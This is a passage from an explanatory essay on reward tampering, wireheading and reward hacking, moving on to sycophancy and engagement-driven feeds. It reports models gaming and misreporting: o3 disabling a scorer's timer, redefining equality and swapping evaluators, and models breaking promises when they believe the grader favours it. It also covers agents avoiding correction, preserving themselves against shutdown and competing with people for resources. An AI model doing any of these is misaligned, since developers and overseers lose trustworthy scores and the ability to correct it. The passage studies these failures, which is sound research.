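An agent that treats its reward as evidence of what is good can still have a reason to tamper with that evidence. In an example from Everitt and Hutter, a chess agent can either reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose on purpose. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to losing being worth +1. If it loses and also sets its sensor to read 1, it will take the reading as proof that losing is good. It therefore expects a value of 1 from this plan and prefers it to the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without further restrictions,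 this kind of agent makes the same choices as an ordinary reward maximiser.

Their solution is to apply the previous section's check, which requires the reward the agent expects to match the reward it believes would be correct. This rules out losing with an altered sensor, because the agent is certain it will see a 1 but doubts that 1 is correct. Losing without tampering has an expected value of −1/3, so the agent chooses the neutral position.

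The check works because it permits only actions that, on average, leave the agent's beliefs about the true utility function unchanged. Everitt and Hutter compare this with looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk should change your beliefs about whether there is any, but deciding to look shouldn't. If an agent holds a picture of milk in front of its eyes as it opens the door, it has already decided what it will see, so seeing milk is no evidence that there is any in the fridge.

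They also tested the idea in a small simulation with 20 states, rewards from −3 to 3 and ten possible utility functions. The ordinary agent always went to a state where a faulty sensor showed a reward of 3. Under most settings, the check restricted the other agent to states where the sensor worked. The simulation confirms that the mathematics works as intended, but the agent could pick any state it liked, so the result is only weak evidence of whether engineers could build such an agent for a real factory.

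The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also assumes that the agent's beliefs about rewards and about utility functions agree whenever nobody has tampered with the sensor, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee this. Removing the agent's motive to tamper doesn't prevent accidents or interference by someone else. In the neutral chess position, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the check, because 0 is the correct reward there whatever the true utility function is. If one of the candidate utility functions values the tampered reward itself, every reading will be consistent with that function. In the model, the judge's verdict is correct by definition, so the model offers no protection against an agent that changes the judge's mind.

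### Judging the future by the present reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simpler idea, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine. Write R_t for the reward function that the agent has at time t and s_t for the state of the world at that time. An ordinary agent plans for a high value of

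Σ R_t(s_t),

so it can gain by changing R_t to something more generous. Under *current-reward-function optimisation*, the agent at time k plans for a high value of

Σ R_k(s_t)

instead. It scores every future state with the reward function it has now, so a more generous function later adds nothing to the total.

They illustrate the idea in a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly favours rocks. A user will correct the mistake if the agent visits, and the agent can also step on two switches that flip the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. Everitt and colleagues compare three agents:

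| Agent | What it does about its reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | Sets both rewards to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current function and plans for the effects of changes to it | Avoids the user and the switches | Rocks |
| Uses its current function and ignores the effects of such changes | Leaves the switches alone and doesn't avoid the user | Diamonds |

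The agent that collects only rocks is acting as Omohundro predicted. It expects that a correction would make it stop collecting rocks, which is bad according to its current reward function, so it stays away from the user. The same tendency that keeps an agent with a good goal from wireheading also makes an agent with a mistaken goal avoid correction by its designers. The agent that collects diamonds chooses each action as if its current goal would also control all its later actions. It therefore has no reason to prevent a correction, but it also won't protect a good reward function from accidents.

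These results depend on three main assumptions. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the function, the agent might change it to persuade them that it would cooperate. The function must also score states of the world rather than its own future versions. Finally, for the agent that plans for changes, the function must not carry information about the world, or the agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.

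Even if all three hold, the design doesn't prevent the agent from falsifying the reward function's inputs. If plan B rewrites the formula so that zero items score a million points, the present formula gives plan B zero and the agent chooses plan A. But if the formula uses the counter's value and plan B changes the counter, the present formula gives plan B a million points. Similarly, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and its current reward function would reward this.

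Everitt and colleagues address this problem with Hibbard's idea of calculating reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has altered its counter to show a million still believes that the warehouse is empty, so it gets no reward for the false count. But the reward function has to identify the agent's beliefs correctly, and perhaps nobody knows how a neural network represents an empty warehouse. If the function mistakenly rewards some unusual belief, the agent could gain by getting itself to hold that belief.

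Another proposed design is an agent that learns the intended reward function from what users tell it but cannot influence what that function is. Such an agent doesn't resist correction, but its motive to get more information might lead it to interrogate the user forcefully. Combining several of these designs can remove the motive for both kinds of tampering under the stated assumptions, but the combination doesn't help if the reward function described the goal poorly to begin with.

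### Whether a wireheaded agent would be harmless

An agent that chooses plan B might seem like a harmless failure, because it has its million, makes nothing more, and leaves everyone alone. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* gives a reason in a footnote not to worry much about such agents. A reinforcement learner that hijacks its reward may never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware.

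Ring and Orseau reached a different conclusion when they allowed the world to rewrite the agent's program. In the case they analysed, the program can either stay as it is or turn into a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and gets no reward from the delusion box. As long as the original program survives, it can use the box to collect the maximum reward at every step. The ideal reinforcement-learning agent therefore maximises reward by keeping its program intact, and behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. It can fake the reward without blinding itself to everything else.

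The agent therefore still cares about anything that might interrupt its reward, even though it has lost interest in items. Suppose it receives the maximum reward every day and faces a 1% chance each year that somebody will permanently switch it off. It can expect about 100 years of reward. Cutting the risk to 0.1% would raise that to about 1,000 years. This is a tenfold gain for an agent that adds up reward over the long term, and by then it has nothing else to use its abilities for.

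An agent that counts only tomorrow's reward would gain almost nothing from extra security, since its chance of being switched off on any given day is about 0.003%. The goal-seeking agent gets its utility only once, so it needs to stay safe only until it has faked success. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might do this by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent has to replace everything it sees with something predictable, which makes it less able to notice danger.

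In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter draw the much stronger conclusion that humanity would probably not survive if anyone deployed a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner. They argue that the agent can always use more energy to make its reward slightly more secure, for instance by guarding the camera that reads its score. People need some of the same energy, for example to grow food, so the agent has a reason to compete with them.

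The argument for a motive is sound if the agent maximises reward over a long period and knows that people could interrupt it. The footnote's agent may not know that its own program is a physical thing that people can switch off. But an agent capable of plan B knows at least that the counter is physical, so it could still have a reason to guard it. How far it would go is less certain, because reducing an already very small risk adds little, and attacking people could create more risk than it removes. An agent that could easily hide or bargain might prefer to do so, but people could hardly rely on that if the agent became strong enough to win a fight. It therefore seems a mistake to treat wireheading as a safe way for an AI to fail, unless its designers know that it plans only for the short term or can't affect anything beyond its counter.

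### Who would reject the result

The factory's owners want items, so they reject plan B in every case. A reading of a million might please them until they looked in the warehouse.

Whether the agent rejects plan B depends on its earlier goals. An agent that maximises reward ranks plan B above plan A beforehand and has no reason to change its mind afterwards, so it endorses the result, in the thin sense of endorsement that applies to AI systems. An agent whose goal was for useful items to exist wouldn't knowingly choose plan B, because plan B fails by that goal. But it might end up there through an accident, someone else's interference or further training that changed its goal. Its later self might then approve of the million, as the novelist came to approve of her assistant's praise.

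A trained system may have no clear earlier goal by which to judge its plans. If its training reinforced both making items and setting counters, it could be inclined to set the counter even though that plan ranks low by its stated principles.

Hibbard gives a human example of the conflict between earlier and later goals when he explains why he doesn't take methamphetamine. He expects the drug would make him stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife. He cares about both now, so he rejects that future, even though his later self might accept it.

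## What trained AI systems have done to their scores

We can stipulate what a hypothetical factory agent wants, but when researchers see what a trained system did to its score, they have to work out why. They also have to check how the system got its score, since a high score can come from good work, a badly chosen measure or interference with the measurement.

### Scores that rose as results got worse

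The boat-racing agent that circled for points shows a Goodhart effect without wireheading. The game counted its hits correctly, and the agent never interfered with the counter. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, says in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that the agent had no general knowledge of what the objects represented or how people intended the game to be played, so it couldn't have known that it was cheating.

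Gao and colleagues measured how this kind of failure develops. They replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model that had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They trained smaller proxy reward models on up to 90,000 of its choices between answers, then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy. They used either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

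Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, and let R be the gold score relative to its starting level. The fitted curves are

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants with different values for each method. Roughly, α reflects how much early optimisation helps and β how strongly later optimisation undoes the gain.

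The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The KL divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If, for example, α = 1 and β = 0.25, keeping the best of about 150 answers raises the gold score by 1, the maximum gain. Keeping the best of 1,000 raises it by 0.95, and the best of 60,000 by only 0.66, although the proxy score keeps rising. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more gradually and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

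Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had searched only up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on searches of up to 60,000, so the test included data they hadn't used to choose it. They also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Both reached their highest gold scores at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. This is some evidence that a more capable optimiser doesn't always exploit a proxy more, though they tested only two sizes. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

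The experiment's main limitation is that the gold model only stands in for people. Real raters sometimes choose answers that merely look right, and the experiment omits this error. The proxies were also built much like the gold model, so they may have matched its judgments better than they would have matched people's. The decline is an ordinary Goodhart effect, since the language models could only write answers and had no access to the reward model.

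Later studies found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted those results too, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. GPT-4 judged the answers, so the "true" score again came from a model. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and added the amount of preference data to the formula. Their version explains 97% to 99% of the variation. The pattern is therefore well established for artificial judges, but it is still uncertain how soon it would appear with human judges.

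### Models that set their own grades

Africa and Ting trained two small models that, in one condition, both wrote answers and chose the number that served as their reward. In a control condition, the models did not grade themselves, and the reward was an outside measure of accuracy. Each model trained for 500 rounds on 100 examples of a task.

Llama-3.1-8B's reward and accuracy when writing summaries were both about 0.20 in the control condition. When the model set its own reward, its reward was about 0.95 but its accuracy was only about 0.05. Once nearly every grade is close to the maximum, good and bad answers earn the same reward, so training no longer favours the good ones. Mistral-7B inflated its grades on single-digit arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right, so a model can evidently wirehead and learn its task at the same time.

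This is the clearest case of wireheading among the experiments described here, but it is weak evidence that a model would seek out control of its reward. Africa and Ting gave the models that control, and using it took no planning. High grades always came with high rewards, so the training algorithm strengthened the models' tendency to give high grades. This could have happened even if the models had no representation of their reward.

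### Frontier models and the programs that score them

In METR's 2025 tests, models tampered with their scores, though nobody had given them control of those scores. The tests were programming and AI research tasks, and most of METR's examples come from o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its code found the correct answer in the scorer's memory, returned it, and disabled a step the scorer needed to measure running time. In another task, o3 redefined "equals" so that any comparison with the correct answer came out true. In a third, it replaced the function that evaluated its work with one that always reported success.

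Disabling the timer, redefining "equals" and replacing the evaluator are all wireheading, because each changes how the score is produced. Copying the stored answer is closer to what the Texarkana contractors did, since a scorer can mark a copied answer accurately. But METR notes in a footnote that o3 received no reward for these scores. METR was only testing the model, so the tampering is evidence of what o3 had learned in training, where similar tricks had presumably been rewarded.

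Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort reward hacking into four levels, which they expect models to climb as they become more capable and optimisation intensifies:

1. exaggerating surface features that raters like, such as length
2. taking shortcuts that the score can't detect, such as inventing the reasoning behind a correct answer
3. exploiting the weaknesses of whatever does the judging
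4. tampering with tests, logs or sensors

The experiments only partly fit this order. o3, which was far more capable than the models Gao and colleagues used, reached the fourth level. But Africa and Ting's small models took over their own grading within 500 rounds, so access to the score probably matters at least as much as capability.

Access may also explain why o3's cheating varied so much between tests. METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks, HCAST, and in over 30% of runs on another, RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. In RE-Bench the model could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted o3 to try. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder. METR thinks it missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher.

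METR then checked whether clearer instructions would help, by adding a sentence or more to the prompt for one task and running o3 20 times on each version. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

| Added to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| "Please do not cheat" | 80% |
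| "Please do not reward hack" | 70% |
| A statement that the code would help Alzheimer's research, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

None of the requests in the table came close to stopping the cheating. The table doesn't show that asking for the intended method makes cheating worse, because with 20 runs per version, the gap between 80% and 70% is only two runs and could easily be chance. People who took METR's tests could earn money for high scores, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. Others rarely cheated in simpler ways, such as by not starting their clock on time.

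A year later, cheating had become common enough to spoil a measurement. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its *time horizon*, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. The result depends on how the cheating is counted:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
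|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly. Excluding the runs with cheating, however, removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

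The cheating METR describes in this evaluation falls between an ordinary Goodhart effect and wireheading. In early submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed the secret tests, and on another task it extracted source code containing the expected answer. It got information it wasn't supposed to have, but the scorer could still mark the final answer correctly.

According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the UK's AI Security Institute caught five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs on cybersecurity tasks, even though the tasks had clear rules. The institute found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thought that training methods mattered a great deal. Rogero reviews studies with conflicting findings on whether more capable models cheat more. After OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform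 Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, METR concluded that interest in how the scorer worked seemed to have driven the attack.

The most recent comparisons show even larger differences between models. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, on which Grok cheated in 78% of cases, Gemini and DeepSeek in 75%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a separate comparison by the security company Gray Swan, which found rates of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These differences suggest that capable models don't inevitably cheat often. But a low rate could also mean that a model is better at hiding its cheating, and neither report rules that out.

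### Three explanations

Researchers have offered three main explanations for this behaviour. The model may pursue reward as such, working out what the grader will score highly and aiming for that. It may have acquired habits in training that persist where they no longer pay. Or it may have misunderstood what it was allowed to do. The explanations make different predictions:

| What researchers change | If the model pursues reward | If it has a habit | If it misunderstood |
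|---|---|---|---|
| They clearly forbid the shortcut | It continues, unless it expects a penalty | It mostly continues | It stops |
| They convince the model that the shortcut no longer raises the score | It stops | It continues | It may continue |
| They convince the model that the grader now rewards something else | It switches to that | It doesn't change | It changes only if it thinks users want that too |

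Misunderstanding probably explains a fair amount of what evaluators call cheating. Rogero describes an audit by the software company Cursor, in which a model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max to fix real software faults. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had found an existing fix instead of working one out. That defeats the purpose of the test, but a programmer at work would be expected to look for an existing fix. A similar objection applies to CheatBench. Channel 24's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, a third-hand account, reports that CheatBench's designers planted files containing the answers without expressly forbidding the models to use them. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control the cheating.

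But misunderstanding can't explain o3's behaviour in METR's prompt experiment, where adding "Please do not cheat" to the prompt made no difference. It is also a poor explanation for the British tests, in which models took some actions that the rules explicitly prohibited.

The best evidence that training instils habits comes from behaviour that gains the model nothing. In one of METR's tasks, o3 often wrote code to read the answers to a programming contest, although nobody had supplied any answers. METR counted this as reward hacking because the model might have learned to do it by cheating in training. Rogero gives a stranger example from OpenAI, which had built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on it mentioned them more, OpenAI used some of their answers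 to train further models, and several ended up fixated on goblins. This is an ordinary Goodhart effect, and a tendency strengthened by training is enough to explain it.

According to Rogero, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which learned to reward hack also became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. The wider misbehaviour is a side effect of the training rather than another Goodhart effect, because sabotaging research doesn't by itself raise a score.

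Anthropic had more success with *inoculation prompting*, telling the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. The model can then cheat without disobeying anyone. If this reduces the wider misbehaviour, training had probably reinforced something like "break the rules when it helps", not just a particular trick. Rogero cautions that the method has gaps and that nobody understands well why it works.

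### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a model that pursues reward behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, changed models' beliefs about the grader to tell the two apart (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

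The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party wants, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no examples to imitate. Including leadership's opposite preference mattered because in earlier trials models had inferred that if one party wanted something, the others probably did too.

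Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, on a coding task that they could complete only by breaking the promise. Højmark and colleagues ran this on an early and a late version of o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
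|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader wanted the task finished multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. In one transcript, the late version recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure, but it made the promise and broke it after reasoning that the grader would run the tests anyway.

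Other results count against the possibility that the late version had simply absorbed the documents better. Højmark and colleagues also used documents about coding style, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks, and set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law against one another. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader, while conflicts between the other three parties came out much as before. The increase was clear on some coding tests but weak or uncertain on others.

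Højmark and colleagues also checked the method against known answers by training one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. The method identified which was which in most cases, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

The late version had made an explicit promise, and whether it kept the promise depended on what it believed about the grader, so neither misunderstanding nor a narrow habit explains its behaviour. But pursuing reward may itself be a broad habit of working out what the grader wants and doing it. This is compatible with Turner's argument that training doesn't automatically make reward a system's goal, since the early version showed the tendency only weakly. The experiment also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other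 goal.

The grader rewards finished tasks and the model finishes the task, so breaking the promise isn't wireheading. But the experiment reveals a motive that could lead to wireheading if the model also had access to the grader.

Højmark and colleagues then tested whether training a model to cheat gives it this motive. They compared ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained to reward hack, giving each a harmless choice between two ways of writing a list in code. On average, reversing the grader's supposed preference shifted the choice by 33 percentage points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and by 86 in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. Learning to cheat seems to increase reward-seeking in general, but by very different amounts depending on the model.

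According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that steering Claude Fable 5 away from its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The representation therefore probably played a part in how the model earned its reward.

These findings make pursuit of reward a serious explanation for some models' behaviour, but they don't show that it caused the cheating METR saw. Unlike a released model, the o3 versions in the promise experiment had no safety training. Researchers could test the explanation more directly by taking a released model that cheats and training it to believe that one shortcut no longer raises its score. If the model kept using that shortcut, habit would be the better explanation, but if it switched to another that did raise its score, it would be pursuing the score.

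### What a disavowal shows

After o3 had planned to take the stored answer and disable the timer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. It didn't give that answer about everything it did, since on some other tasks it reliably answered that its actions were in line with what users wanted. The ten answers are good evidence about this plan, but because they all concern the same plan, they provide very little evidence about how often o3 recognises its own cheating.

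The answers show that o3 could classify the plan correctly when asked, unlike the boat-racing agent, which had no notion of what anyone intended. But the question itself may have prompted that judgement, so the answers don't show that o3 was applying it when it made the plan.

o3's answers are also not evidence that it rejected the plan, because METR asked about the user's intention. Frankfurt's unwilling addict and his wanton could both report that their doctor disapproves of the drug, but only the unwilling addict wishes he didn't take it. METR reports that models also claim they would never cheat, which is closer to a rejection. But developers train models to be honest and to follow instructions, so a model could learn to make that claim without it affecting what the model does.

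In the thin sense of endorsement that applies to AI systems, cheating ranks low by the principles o3 states but high by whatever goals or habits it acts on. In METR's prompt experiment, o3 cheated in at least 70% of runs.

Models' disavowals aren't a reliable way to detect cheating either. In the British tests, models described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases, according to The Decoder. Even when they admitted what they had done, they often said it was allowed. Some may have been right, since the rules can be unclear, but a model's own account doesn't help someone detect cheating if the model calls it acceptable.

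A disavowal made before the act is more informative, because nobody has asked for it. Channel 24 describes a Claude Opus model that had failed seven times to design a protein and then found a file with another agent's results. The model wrote that it shouldn't look at the file or copy it, then read it a second later. If the account is accurate, the model had already judged that it shouldn't read the file, and that judgement didn't stop it. This looks a lot like the unwilling addict, but the sentence in the log could equally be a phrase that training had made likely.

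Actions that require the model to give something up would be better evidence. Portenoy's patient, who couldn't stop using her brain stimulator, asked others to take it away. Researchers could let a model lock the scoring program before it starts work, when the model knows that honest work will probably earn it a lower score. A model that usually cheats when it can, but chooses the lock, would be acting on its disavowal.

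The model could make even that choice to please a grader. Højmark and colleagues found transcripts in which models sided with users because they predicted that graders would reward it. The test would therefore need two copies of the model, one that expects graders to reward locking the scorer and one that expects them to penalise it. If both copies chose the lock, it would be much harder to dismiss the disavowal as wording the model had learned to produce.

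## How people and AI systems reach outcomes that none of them endorses

An assistant can flatter its users even though it says, when asked, that honesty matters more. Users who wanted the truth can still rate the flattery highly, and a company that set out to build an honest assistant can keep training it on those ratings. This can happen without anyone lying, tampering with a score or wanting the result.

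### A loop that runs on approval

Approval is the proxy U in this case, and the true goal V is roughly that people get answers that are true and useful to them. The loop has four steps:

1. A company trains an assistant on people's ratings.
2. The assistant gets better at whatever earns high ratings, which includes some flattery.
3. People who use it become accustomed to agreement, and their idea of a good answer shifts.
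4. Their new ratings train the next assistant, or help the company choose between candidates for it.

Invented numbers show how much the third step can matter. Suppose an untrained model flatters in 10% of its answers, and raters prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one 55% of the time. The usual formula for reward models then gives the flattering answer a reward about 0.2 points higher. Training with a KL penalty of β = 0.2 multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.2/0.2), or about 2.7, so the trained assistant flatters in 23% of its answers.

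If the company trained every later assistant from the same starting model and the raters' tastes stayed the same, each assistant would flatter in 23% of its answers. But suppose that using the first assistant raises the raters' preference for flattery from 55% to 60%, and using the second raises it to 65%. The second assistant then flatters in 46% of its answers and the third in 71%, although the raters' preference has risen by only ten points.

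Somebody could object at every step:

| Step | Who could object | Why the objection may not come, or may not matter |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ratings | The company, which wants true answers | Ratings usually agree with quality, and it has no better measure on that scale |
| Learning to flatter | The assistant, if it states a principle of honesty | Nobody asks it, and the training algorithm responds only to the reward |
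| Shifting judgements | The users | Each answer pleases them, and they don't see the one they might have had |
| Training the next assistant | The users as they were before | Only their present selves give ratings |

The publisher who put test drills into a textbook knew the school board's target and exploited it, which is adversarial Goodhart. This loop can happen without anyone doing that, but all four steps have to work in practice, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

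### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI went through the first two steps in public. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them more. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It admitted that "we focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*).

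OpenAI didn't endorse the result. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists honesty among the principles in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Many users didn't endorse the result either, since the withdrawal followed widespread complaints, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

So people can break the loop, sometimes within days. But this failure was easy to spot, because the model praised almost any idea users proposed. A smaller increase in flattery might have pleased the same people without making them suspicious. Three days is also too short for anyone's judgement to shift much, so the episode provides no evidence about the third and fourth steps.

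### Whether flattery changes people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often language models flatter users. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all the chosen posts, the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, a model told 51% of these writers that they weren't at fault.

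The researchers then ran an experiment in which 800 people each discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI model for eight rounds. Some talked to a version that sided with them, and others to one that didn't. On seven-point scales, people whose model sided with them rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the model's answers about 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. In a second experiment, 804 people read an answer to an invented dispute, and the effects on their judgement were larger.

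The loop occurs only when the answers that change people's judgement also win their approval. The flattering model mentioned the other person in the dispute less often, which may be why people didn't notice that anything was missing.

The experiment compared two AI models with each other and had no group that talked to neither, so part of the gap may have come from the second model talking people out of their position. Nobody had independently judged who was right in the participants' own conflicts, and some participants may have been right to stand firm. Participants also reported their intentions straight after one conversation, which is weak evidence about how months of use would change anyone's idea of a good answer.

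### What users approved of

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use of Claude by analysing 1.5 million conversations from about a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. They call this *disempowerment potential* rather than disempowerment because one can seldom tell from a transcript what the user really valued or did next.

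Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, which would still be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some kind.

To see how users rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The conversations the researchers flagged as risky had a higher share of thumbs up than average. They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval was still above average where users had visibly adopted a false belief. It was much lower where users had handed over a judgement or an action in a way that went against their own values, and these conversations often contained expressions of regret. Some people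 wrote things like "it wasn't me" after sending a partner or relative a message that the assistant had drafted.

The split suggests that ratings reflect harm only after the user has discovered it. Someone who sent the wrong message finds out from the reply, but someone whose assistant has confirmed his false belief that the neighbours are spying on him has no reason to complain and will probably be grateful. His approval is nearly worthless as evidence that the assistant helped him, because it comes from the belief that the assistant reinforced.

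These ratings are weaker evidence that users *prefer* such answers. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who come for reassurance may also be easier to please than people whose code doesn't work, although the pattern held within each subject area.

### Whether the shifted judgements train the next system

The fourth step has the least support. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated conversations that were risky rose between late 2024 and late 2025, as we would expect from the loop. But more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback, or users may have grown more comfortable disclosing personal problems. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations, and they don't attribute the rise to any model.

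They also tested directly whether a reward model passes on users' apparent preference for disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invite such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and selected the answer that a reward model scored highest from larger and larger samples. The reward model came from training meant to make assistants helpful, honest and harmless. Selecting from larger samples did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

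This counts against the simplest version of the loop, in which each round of training increases whatever users like. Developers mix ratings with other data and written principles, which may dampen the effect. But the mixture didn't correct the problem, since the reward model still chose disempowering answers when better ones were available. The prompts were artificial, and the test covered only one company's reward model. A company that relied more on raw ratings might get a different result.

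### Feeds that learn from engagement

A social media feed's ranking algorithm can learn from what people do, without needing ratings. This gives it far more data, but it can't distinguish interest from irritation. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or staying on it for at least two minutes.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The participants then judged all the tweets in random order.

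The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). They also made readers feel worse about those opponents (by 0.17). Participants didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with this ranking than with a chronological feed, so the ranking was raising the measure the company could see most easily.

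Because both sets of tweets went to the same people, the difference can't come from angry users following angry accounts. But the study covered only one point in time, so it can't show whether the feed changed anyone's tastes. Readers also reported that they felt happier, as well as more angry, sad and anxious, when reading the tweets the algorithm chose.

Asking people what they want still leaves some problems. The researchers built a third feed from the tweets each participant said they valued. It contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. A platform that adopted it would be optimising another proxy, with different faults.

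### A trap that people can see

Users of a flattering assistant may fail to object because they haven't noticed anything wrong. In other cases, people know they would be better off without something but keep using it anyway.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested whether TikTok and Instagram are cases of this kind. They recruited more than 1,000 American college students and asked those who used a platform to put a price on giving it up for four weeks. The answers could have real consequences, because a student might later receive an offer and have to act on the price they had named. The researchers asked about three situations:

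| Who gives up the platform for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Must receive $55 | Must receive $47 |
| The student, after other participants have received offers to leave | Must receive $39 | Must receive $37 |
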